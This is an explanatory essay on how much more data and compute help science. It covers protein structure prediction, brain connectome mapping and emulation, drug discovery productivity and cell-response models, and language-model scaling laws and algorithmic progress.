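A predicted structure is usually a single shape, but proteins move, and many have to change shape to work. AlphaFold 2 is designed to predict the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. *BioEmu2* (2026) describes a model designed to generate the range of shapes that a protein takes. The model also predicts single structures about as well as leading programs, but very large groups of proteins remain difficult. For one group with 4,020 amino acids, its error was 71.2 Å, which fell to 5.0 Å when the researchers specified a single contact between two chains. They found that, for structures of this size, producing physically realistic shapes was a bigger obstacle than computing power.

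Knowing how two molecules fit together also does not tell researchers how strongly they bind, which is a serious limit for drug development. Binding strength depends on small differences in energy. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole, about a sixtieth of the energy needed to break a typical bond between two carbon atoms, changes the predicted strength tenfold. In *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2*, larger models were no better than medium-sized ones at predicting antibody binding without extra training.

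AlphaFold 2 does not show how a protein folds. Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from the network's calculation, and these improve smoothly toward the final answer. But the network starts with every amino acid at the same point and often breaks the chain while rearranging it, which a real protein cannot do.

The Anton simulations offer an explanation of folding that researchers can test experimentally. Some parts of the chain often take their final form briefly while the protein is still unfolded, and Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues found that these parts tend to fold first. In most of the proteins, the parts formed in much the same order each time.

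Three versions of protein G, a small bacterial protein, fold into the same overall shape by different routes, so even a perfect prediction of their final shapes would not reveal how they fold. The protein has two hairpins, places where the chain doubles back on itself. Experiments indicate that the second hairpin forms first in the natural protein, and the first hairpin forms first in a redesigned version called NuG2. Lindorff-Larsen's team simulated a third version, with a sequence intermediate between those of the other two, and found that either hairpin could form first.

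## Brain mapping: a complete wiring diagram is not an explanation

Researchers can map a brain's structure, like a protein's, without learning how the brain works. Brains process information with neurons, cells that pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain, or in a piece of one, and the synapses between them. Biologists have had a connectome of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with a few gaps, since 1986. Connectomes of the adult fruit fly followed in 2024 and 2025.

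### Four steps from tissue to map

The thinnest branches of a neuron are so fine that following them usually takes an electron microscope. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, describe how they mapped about a cubic millimeter of a mouse's brain. The work had four steps, each with a different bottleneck:

1. Preserve the tissue with chemicals and slice it. A machine cut 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) thick. People watched it around the clock for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row would break the trail of every neuron that passed through them. Instruments and skilled labor limit this step.
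2. Photograph the slices. Five automated electron microscopes ran for about six months and produced 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of images. The number of microscopes sets the pace.
3. Trace the cells. Software aligns the images, and neural networks work out which parts belong to the same cell and where the synapses are. This step depends on compute and algorithms.
4. Correct the errors. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two neurons into one, and people have to find and fix these mistakes. Labor limits this step.

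A small tracing error can leave many synapses out of the map. The longest excitatory axon (output branch) that the team corrected runs for 18.9 millimeters and has 2,483 output synapses. If the software stops following it near the cell body, the map will miss nearly all of them.

By September 2024, the team had made more than a million corrections but had corrected the axons of only 1,433 neurons, and some of those axons were still incomplete. An axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader can make about 500 a week, so one axon takes between a day and two weeks. At that rate, correcting the axons of all the roughly 120,000 neurons in the cubic millimeter would take about 500 to 5,000 person-years.

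| Connectome | Neurons | Synapses detected | Microscopes | Correction by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | About 300 | About 10,000 | Electron microscopy | People did all the tracing |
| Female fly brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 130 million | Used existing images | 33 person-years |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord, 2025 | 166,691 | 312 million | 7 for 13 months | 44 person-years |
| Cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, 2025 | About 120,000 | 524 million | 5 for 6 months | Over a million edits, unfinished |

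The fly figures come from *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) and *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025). In both projects, correction took about half an hour per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates the total cost for the worm at about $5 million in 2025 prices, or $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron.

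Even a finished connectome is incomplete. In both fly maps, only about 40% of the detected synapses connect two corrected neurons, mostly because nobody has reattached many of the tiniest twigs. The maps usually still capture strong connections, because these consist of many synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses, and the strong connections in their map largely agree with those in an earlier map of part of another fly's brain.

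### What a whole mouse brain would take

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. In 2023 the research charity Wellcome estimated that imaging them all would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and that the whole mapping project could take up to 17 years, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that manual correction would take about 100,000 person-years, or just under three hours per neuron.

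Software has since reduced that figure. One AI system made about a tenth as many errors in tracing mouse axons as earlier methods did, and it sped up correction by as much as 84 times relative to earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain, which would leave about 1,200 person-years. *MoGen* (Rieger, 2026) describes a program that generates artificial neuron shapes as training data. The extra data reduced the remaining errors by 4.4%, which the developers expect to save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If labor falls in proportion to errors, the whole job would take about 3,600 person-years.

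The table shows how this changes the budget. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping technology, adapted the cost of alignment and tracing from Wellcome's figures. The last column keeps Wellcome's implied cost of $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year and changes only the amount of labor.

| Step | 2023 estimate | With 1,200 to 3,600 person-years of correction |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $200–300 million |
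| Alignment and tracing | $800 million | $800 million |
| Correction | $7–21 billion | $80–750 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $1.1–1.9 billion |

If these figures are right, alignment and tracing, which are mostly computation, would become the most expensive step, and better algorithms would have shifted the bottleneck from labor to compute. But the 84-fold speedup is a best case from a small volume of cortex, and *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) still describes correction as the dominant cost. Correction time also varies greatly by cell type. In the mouse retina, *Eyewire II* reports median times from 2 minutes for one type to 41 minutes for another.

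Newer imaging methods might not need electron microscopes. In expansion microscopy, researchers make the tissue swell until an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses. The method also preserves labels on particular proteins, which are mostly invisible in electron microscopy. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in mice that uses such labels to help software trace neurons. If neighboring neurons carry different combinations of proteins, software can match two pieces of the same neuron across a gap. E11 Bio hopes to map a mouse brain in five years for $100 million, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. This is the developer's own forecast. With electron microscopy, imaging alone would cost more than that.

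### Recording neurons at work

In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimeter of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. Bae and colleagues came fairly close to getting both. Before slicing the tissue, they recorded the activity of about 76,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. But they could not record all of those neurons at once, so they needed 14 sessions over several days.

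Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* credits most of this growth to better electrodes and says the algorithms for separating the neurons' signals did not improve as much.

Growth has since been faster. At the old rate, the number would have risen about fivefold between 2008 and 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrode recordings went from a few hundred neurons to several thousand. Calcium imaging, which uses molecules that glow when a neuron is active, went from a few thousand neurons to about a million in the mouse cortex. This method typically takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second and misses many of the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. Counting both the number of neurons and the speed of recording,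 Zanichelli and colleagues estimate a hundredfold improvement since 2008, equivalent to doubling about every two and a half years.

A million neurons is only 1% to 2% of a mouse brain. Reaching all 70 million would take about 43 years at the old rate and 16 at the recent one, but neither rate is likely to hold that long. Mappers can take years to photograph dead tissue, whereas researchers recording activity have to work in real time on a living brain without damaging it. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

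### Same wiring, different behavior

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but a signal's effect also depends on the strength of each synapse and on whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Suppose neuron A has ten synapses onto C and ten onto B, and B has ten onto C. Each synapse changes the next neuron's activity by 0.1 for every unit of activity in the neuron before it. If all the synapses are excitatory, one unit of activity in A raises C by 1 directly and by another 1 through B, for a total of 2. If B inhibits C, the two effects cancel and C does not respond. A map that only counts synapses would look the same in both cases.

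Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from what models based on the worm's anatomy predicted. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from chemical signals that travel outside synapses, which a wiring diagram does not include.

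A laptop can easily simulate 300 simplified neurons, so computing power is not the obstacle to a full model of the worm. Existing models reproduce some behaviors, such as basic movement. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, describes a model that reproduces activity in a core group of neurons that control movement. But no model yet accounts for the worm's behavior as a whole.

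Computing power is no longer the main obstacle, even for simulating a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of one needs about 10^14 operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One modern graphics processor can supply the speed, but the memory would take four to seven processors. Researchers have also run simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain. Hardware can therefore handle the size, but these simulations cannot reproduce any particular brain without measurements of its connections and their strengths.

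### Wiring plus a guess about its purpose

Models of the fly have done better. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used the measured wiring of 64 cell types to model the neurons that detect motion in the fly's visual system. They could not determine from the wiring how strong each connection was or how each type of neuron responded to its inputs. They assumed the circuit's purpose was to detect motion and trained the model to do this on videos, adjusting only the unknown values. The trained model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although they had not trained it on any recorded activity.

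According to Zanichelli and colleagues, other models cover the whole fly brain and have correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. Philip Shiu, one of their co-authors, led the development of such a model. So a wiring diagram can be very informative when researchers know enough about the brain beyond its wiring. The motion circuit may be an unusually favorable case, because its purpose is fairly clear. It is much harder to say what single task the worm's nervous system performs, or which task to assume for most parts of a mouse brain.

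Combining wiring with activity has also produced general findings in the mouse. Bae and colleagues report that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other across several layers and visual areas of the cortex. The finding relied on a neural network that predicts how the mouse's neurons will respond to a video. That network learned from recorded activity alone, so it could predict the responses without representing the circuit that produces them.

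### Would these methods work on a computer chip?

Even with complete data on a brain, researchers might not know whether their analysis of it was correct. Jonas and Kording therefore tried common neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand completely (*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, 2017). They simulated the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor with about 3,500 transistors, running the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They had the full wiring diagram and could record every transistor at once, without noise.

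One of their tests imitated lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling some transistors stopped only one of the games. A researcher might conclude that the chip contains "*Donkey Kong* transistors," but each of these transistors helps with a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that only one game happens to need at startup. With the other methods, they also found real patterns in the data, but the patterns didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

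The experiment is good evidence that complete data do not guarantee understanding, but several differences limit how far it applies to brains. A chip runs whatever program is in memory, so its wiring alone could never explain *Donkey Kong*. Much of a fly's behavior, by contrast, seems to be built into its wiring, which is similar from one fly to the next. Neurons are also more specialized than transistors, so damaging one may reveal more about its function. Neuroscientists also usually test hypotheses about what a circuit is for, as Lappalainen's team did, instead of only looking for patterns in data.

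The scale of the damage also matters. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable published before the microprocessor experiment, describes a researcher who studies computers damaged by hammer blows. She correctly finds that a working display depends on the video card. Lesions can therefore identify a real component when the damaged part corresponds to one, but they do not explain how that component works.

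### Kurzweil and the "complexity brake"

These results bear on a dispute about whether faster computers and better brain scans will lead to machines with human-level intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that they would. He expected that by the end of the 2020s, scans would reveal how each region of the brain works and computers would be powerful enough for engineers to apply the same principles in them. He told ACM Ubiquity in 2006 that information technology was doubling in power every year and would improve a billionfold in 25 years.

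Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied in 2011 that hardware is useless without the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways they thought people might get it: by understanding the brain in detail, by copying it, or by building something equivalent from scratch. They considered none of these likely by 2045. They expected understanding to come slowly because of a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to make further progress. They thought copying the brain would not avoid this problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts their argument that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate flight.

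Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, objected that software was improving exponentially too. He cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. He also argued that the brain must be simpler than its wiring suggests, and must repeat the same patterns many times, because the human genome, which contains the brain's design, compresses to about 50 million bytes.

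In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), Lincoln Cannon made a different objection, that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it.

So far, Kurzweil's timetable for brain scanning looks much too optimistic. The cost of mapping a neuron fell about 165-fold between the worm connectome and 2025, halving roughly every five years. Halving every two years would have made it more than 700,000 times cheaper. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this level of detail is about a cubic millimeter, and by 2025 researchers had fully corrected only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that correcting a whole human brain at the same rate would take about 300 billion hours of work, though new software should greatly reduce this.

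His forecast that computing power would grow a billionfold in 25 years was also too high. At that rate, computers would be about 16 million times more powerful for the same price after 20 years, whereas doubling every two years gives a factor of about 1,000.

The fly connectomes partly support Kurzweil's argument about repetition. Berg and colleagues sorted the male fly's 166,691 neurons into 11,691 types, or about 14 neurons per type. That is a lot of repetition, but it still leaves thousands of types to understand. A brain produced by a short genome may also be hard to understand, just as Go is a complex game despite its short rules.

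The worm's wiring diagram was not enough to predict how signals travel, which supports Allen and Greaves's point about the bird. It also weakens Cannon's objection. People may be able to copy a brain without understanding it, but they need to know which details to copy, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe that as a central unresolved question. The complexity brake is less convincing as a general law, because better software removed much of the labor from connectomics, and the fly models predicted neural activity within months of the first complete adult brain map.

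Allen and Greaves were also too pessimistic about building AI without first understanding the brain. Language models learned to write prose and computer programs by training on text, without a brain scan or a detailed theory of human thought. Kurzweil was right that machines would become much more capable as computing grew, but progress in AI did not have to wait for the brain research he expected to guide it.

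## Cells and drugs: more data and compute, harder predictions

New drugs cost far more to develop than they used to, even though drug companies have gained cheap sequencing, measured protein structures and faster computers. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for each billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, a hundredfold fall over 60 years. They called this trend Eroom's law, a reference to Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backward.

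The tools improved enormously over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

Scannell and his 2012 co-authors proposed four causes:

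- New drugs have to beat the best old ones, most of which are now cheap generics. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem.
- Regulators demand more evidence after each safety scandal and rarely relax the rules later.
- Companies with high profits hired more people and started more projects without getting proportionally more drugs.
- Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances in patients.

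### A better test or more compounds?

Scannell and Bosley turned the last of these ideas into a mathematical model. A company cannot try thousands of compounds on patients, so it uses substitutes such as cells in a dish or sick mice. The predictive validity of such a test is how closely its ranking of compounds matches the ranking that trials in patients would give. Scannell and Bosley express it as a correlation, ρ, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the test is useless.

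Suppose test scores and results in patients both follow bell curves. A compound that scores y standard deviations above average on the test will, on average, be ρ × y standard deviations above average in patients. The best of 1,000 compounds typically scores about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the test, the best of 10,000 about 3.9 and the best of a million about 4.9. The table shows how far above average the top-scoring compound will be in patients, on average, for three invented values of ρ.

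| Correlation with patients | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as testing ten times as many compounds. If the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the company has to test 1,000 times as many compounds to do equally well. Each tenfold increase in the number tested also helps slightly less than the one before.

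Scannell and Bosley also measured the share of selected compounds that succeed and got similar results over much of the range they examined. They note that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 in correlation small or impossible to detect. Adding more tests is a poor substitute for using a better one. In one of their examples, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes a tenth of the candidates. A company screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds if it uses a single test with a correlation of 0.9, but 70 if it uses three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6.

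They also suggest why validity may have fallen. Good tests, such as animal models of bacterial infection, led to good drugs. Those drugs became cheap generics, so companies lost interest in the diseases and therefore in the tests. That left diseases like Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the tests are poor. This hypothesis fits the history well but is unproven. Companies hardly ever learn how well test scores correlate with results in people, because they try only a few compounds in people, and those are the ones that scored well.

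### A small recovery since 2010

In *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell reports that drug approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and have risen modestly since. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. Half of the 46 were for rare diseases, and Scannell points out that new drugs now have fewer eligible patients each. He thinks predictive validity explains the recovery too. Many rare diseases come from a fault in a single gene, which researchers can reproduce in a laboratory model.

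The financial measures are less encouraging. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reports that the average cost of bringing a drug to launch at the largest companies rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. These companies' expected return on research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 therapies, a new class of obesity and diabetes drugs, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%.

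### Predicting what a cell will do

One possible remedy is a computer model of the cell that predicts the effects of untested drugs and genetic changes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test in a laboratory.

To train such a model, researchers need data on how cells respond. When a gene is active, the cell copies it into messenger RNA, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies in each cell. Researchers separate the cells, give each captured RNA molecule a tag that identifies the molecule and its cell, and then sequence the tagged molecules together. In a method called Perturb-seq, they first turn different genes up or down in a large pool of cells and then measure the RNA this way. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* used data from two such experiments. One covered 1,092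 genetic changes and the other 1,543, and each experiment included more than 170,000 cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven neural networks with some very simple formulas. Five of the seven were foundation models, which had already trained on data from large numbers of cells. In one test, the data came from leukemia cells in which researchers had boosted 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The networks trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simple formula just added the two separate effects:

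prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result for unaltered cells

Every network had a substantially larger error than this sum, which used no data on pairs. The sum cannot predict interactions, where two changes together have an unexpected effect, so the researchers tested those separately. None of the networks was better at finding interactions than a formula that always predicts no change from unaltered cells.

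In another test, the networks had to predict the effect of changing a gene that was never changed in their training data. None was consistently more accurate than predicting the average effect in that data. Size did not seem to help either. The 33-layer version of one foundation model did no better than the 4-layer version.

A simple linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in another cell type did best in this test. Training on huge collections of unaltered cells gave only a small benefit. A model trained only on unaltered cells learns which genes tend to be active together, but this does not show which gene controls the other.

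### Are the comparisons fair?

Other groups have found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline beat the leading networks. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods across ten datasets.

But the usual error measure can give useful predictions a poor score. Suppose a genetic change raises 10 out of 1,000 genes by one unit each. Predicting no change gives a total error of √10, or about 3.2. A network that identifies all ten genes but is off by 0.2 on each of the 1,000 has an error of √(1,000 × 0.2²), or about 6.3. Its error is twice as large, although a biologist would find it much more useful. Predicting the average effect can also score well simply because many genetic changes affect a cell in similar ways, for example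 by putting it under stress.

The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures and concludes that "the jury is still out." But a different measure probably would not help the networks that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested, because that team tried several others, including the error on the genes that changed most, and got the same overall result. For most genes, three of the networks gave the same prediction whichever gene the researchers had altered. The study's weaker point is that it used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines.

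### Noise in the measurements

Datasets are growing quickly. Large genomic and imaging collections now total more than 100 million samples and include Tahoe-100M, a 2025 atlas of cells under various treatments. Whether more data will improve the models depends on what limits them. *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) lists three possible limits: too little data, too little compute and noise in the data.

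Gowri, Sadalski and colleagues (2025) studied measurement noise in *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning*. Single-cell sequencing typically misses well over half of a cell's RNA molecules, so an active gene can get a count of zero. The researchers trained models to summarize each cell, then measured in bits how much the summary revealed about something the model had not seen, such as the age of the embryo the cell came from. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

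For the number of cells, N, they found

I(N) = I∞ − (N / N_sat)^(−s)

Here I∞ is the ceiling with unlimited cells, s sets how fast the model approaches it, and N_sat is the number of cells at which the model is within one bit of the ceiling. N_sat was below 10,000 in most cases, while the datasets held between about 100,000 and 10 million cells. If s were 0.5 and N_sat 10,000, a model trained on a million cells would be 0.1 bits below its ceiling, and training it on ten million would close just 0.07 bits of that gap.

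To study noise, the researchers randomly threw away some of the counted molecules and trained the models again. The results fit this formula, where m is the number of molecules counted per cell:

I(m) = I_max − ½ log₂[(m/m₀ + 1) / (m/m₀ + 2^(−2·I_max))]

I_max is the ceiling with perfect measurement, and the model is within half a bit of it at m₀ molecules per cell. For example, if I_max is 2 bits and m₀ is 1,000, a model gets 1.00 bits from 250 molecules per cell, 1.54 from 1,000, 1.85 from 4,000 and 1.96 from 16,000.

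The next table shows how many molecules per cell each of two neural networks needs to reach 90% of its maximum performance. Geneformer is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, while scVI compresses each cell's counts into a few numbers and explicitly allows for noise.

| What the summary should reveal | Molecules counted per cell | Needed by Geneformer | Needed by scVI |
|---|---|---|---|
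| Age of the embryo | 2,500 | 2,600 | 2,800 |
| State of a related cell | 2,600 | 4,200 | 5,100 |
| State of a neighboring cell | 370 | 2,200 | 5,000 |
| Proteins on the cell's surface | 8,100 | 8,100 | 45,000 |

The measurements are nearly good enough for embryo age, but for surface proteins scVI would need more than five times as many molecules. According to the paper's text, Geneformer is above the 90% level on every dataset, but the paper's table shows it well below that level on two. Geneformer is more robust to noise, but scVI captures 0.4 to 1.4 bits more at its ceiling.

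Gowri and colleagues did not vary model size or compute, but an example shows why the gains from more compute on the same data must level off. Suppose a gene has an average of 10 RNA molecules in healthy cells and 20 in diseased ones, and the machine detects a tenth of them, so the average counts are 1 and 2. If the counts vary randomly around those averages (a Poisson distribution), the best possible rule is to call a cell diseased when the count is 2 or more. That rule is right 66% of the time when both kinds of cell are equally common, and more compute cannot improve on it. Detecting half of the molecules raises the limit to 82%.

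A large model can do better by combining data from many genes, and averaging over many cells gives a less noisy estimate for the group. Both methods only make fuller use of the information the machine recorded. Cheaper sequencing helps if a laboratory has not yet read all the molecules it captured. Once it has read them all, the laboratory needs chemistry that captures more molecules.

Protein sequences are much cleaner data. The protein models the researchers tested barely got worse until about one amino acid in 1,000 was wrong, and modern sequencing makes far fewer errors than that. This may be part of why neural networks have succeeded with protein structure and struggled with cells.

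Better measurement would not fix a test with low predictive validity. Repeating a mouse experiment makes the result more reliable for mice, but it does not make mice better predictors of how patients will respond.

### AI-designed drugs in patients

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Three have reached the last stages:

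| Drug | Condition | What AI contributed | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped assess more than 13,000 compounds | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Scarring of the lungs | Chose the target protein and designed the molecule | Phase III began in September 2026 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Optimized an antibody against a chosen target | Two Phase III trials under way |

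In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. But the drug's success is weak evidence for AI drug discovery, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation and targeted a known protein. The research head of Nimbus, which discovered it, has rejected the label "first AI-approved drug."

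Rentosertib is a better test. In a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters over 12 weeks in those on the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters in those on a placebo. The result is promising, but the trial was small and short. The Phase III trial will treat about 320 patients for a year, with results expected around October 2029.

Other candidates have failed, including a drug from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI drugs tend to do better than others in Phase I, which mainly tests safety, but that the advantage may not last.

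Raising the success rate in Phase II would help more than raising it in Phase I. About 70% of all drugs pass Phase I. Of those, 33% pass Phase II, which first tests whether a drug seems to work, and 25% to 30% of the rest pass Phase III, so only about 6% get through all three. If AI raised the Phase I rate to 90%, the total would rise to about 8%. The same 20-point improvement in Phase II would raise it to about 10% and spare companies many expensive failures.

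So far there is little sign of that improvement. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a review in a leading journal that called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited." The review found that AI has become good at identifying candidates, but that these drugs have the same problems in Phase II as any others.

The time savings also come mostly at the start, in choosing targets and designing molecules. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, so even a prompt approval will come about seven years later. Across the industry, Phase III trials took 12% longer in 2024, according to Deloitte. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Axios he expects AI to speed up statistics and regulatory paperwork, but not the slow work of opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients. Each rentosertib patient must spend a year on the drug, and faster computers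 cannot shorten that.

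## Language models: what more compute buys and what it does not

Developers of language models can train a new version, test it the same day and train another, without waiting for data from patients, microscopes or crystals. Extra computing power therefore improves results faster than in biology. Researchers have also measured its effect more precisely for language models than in most other fields.

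### The scaling law for training loss

A language model takes some text and gives a probability for each possible next token. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The loss, L, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

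In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and other researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula for the loss, often called the Chinchilla law after one of their models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is a floor, which exists because nobody can predict text perfectly, however large the model. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. With the fitted values, the law is

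L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. The table starts with a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, then shows three ways to use 100 times as much compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from size | Loss from data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
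| 100 billion | 20 billion | 0.07 | 0.54 | 2.30 |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.19 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 |

Increasing both together works best. A loss of 2.58 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 7.6%. At a loss of 2.13 the probability is 11.9%, and at the floor it would be 18.5%.

If developers always choose the best balance of model size and training text, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining gap between the model's error and its floor. Halving the gap takes about 90 times as much compute. The error of a weather forecast can approach a fixed minimum in the same way. These gains also require enough text, since a model with ten times the parameters needs roughly ten times the tokens.

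### How fast compute and methods are growing

The training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, according to figures collected by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They warn that data on models since 2024 are scarce. Cheaper hardware accounts for only a small part of this growth. Barnett (2025) estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that computing per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the remaining factor of about 3.5 comes mainly from bigger budgets.

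Loss is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into one scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To isolate the effect of compute, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differed in size but were trained with the same methods and data. Returns were logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in compute adding about 0.39 points on average, a bit more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

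The best models gained about 0.55 points a year. At the Llama rate, 4.5 times more compute would account for about 0.25 points of that gain, and better methods for the other 0.30. But the effect of compute differs among the three model families, so compute's share of the gain could be anywhere from a third to slightly over half.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary even more. Most of those in the table come from the collection by Cunningham and colleagues.

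| What the estimate covers | Compute-equivalent gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 | 8 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.1 to 2.5 | 41 to 98 |
| Pretraining, from historical models | 3 | 240 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 | 530 |
| Capability scale of Ho and colleagues | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 7,800 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 | 100,000 |

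Some of the spread is because the rows cover different stages of training, and later stages have improved quickly. But the first two rows cover the same stage and differ only in model size.

### Where did a 22,000-fold gain come from?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better methods made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the improvements responsible. Neil Thompson, who led the earlier regressions on chess, weather and protein folding, supervised them.

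They started with ablations on a small modern model with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Newer rule for adjusting the parameters (AdamW) | 1.67 |
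| Newer way to represent the order of tokens | 1.44 |
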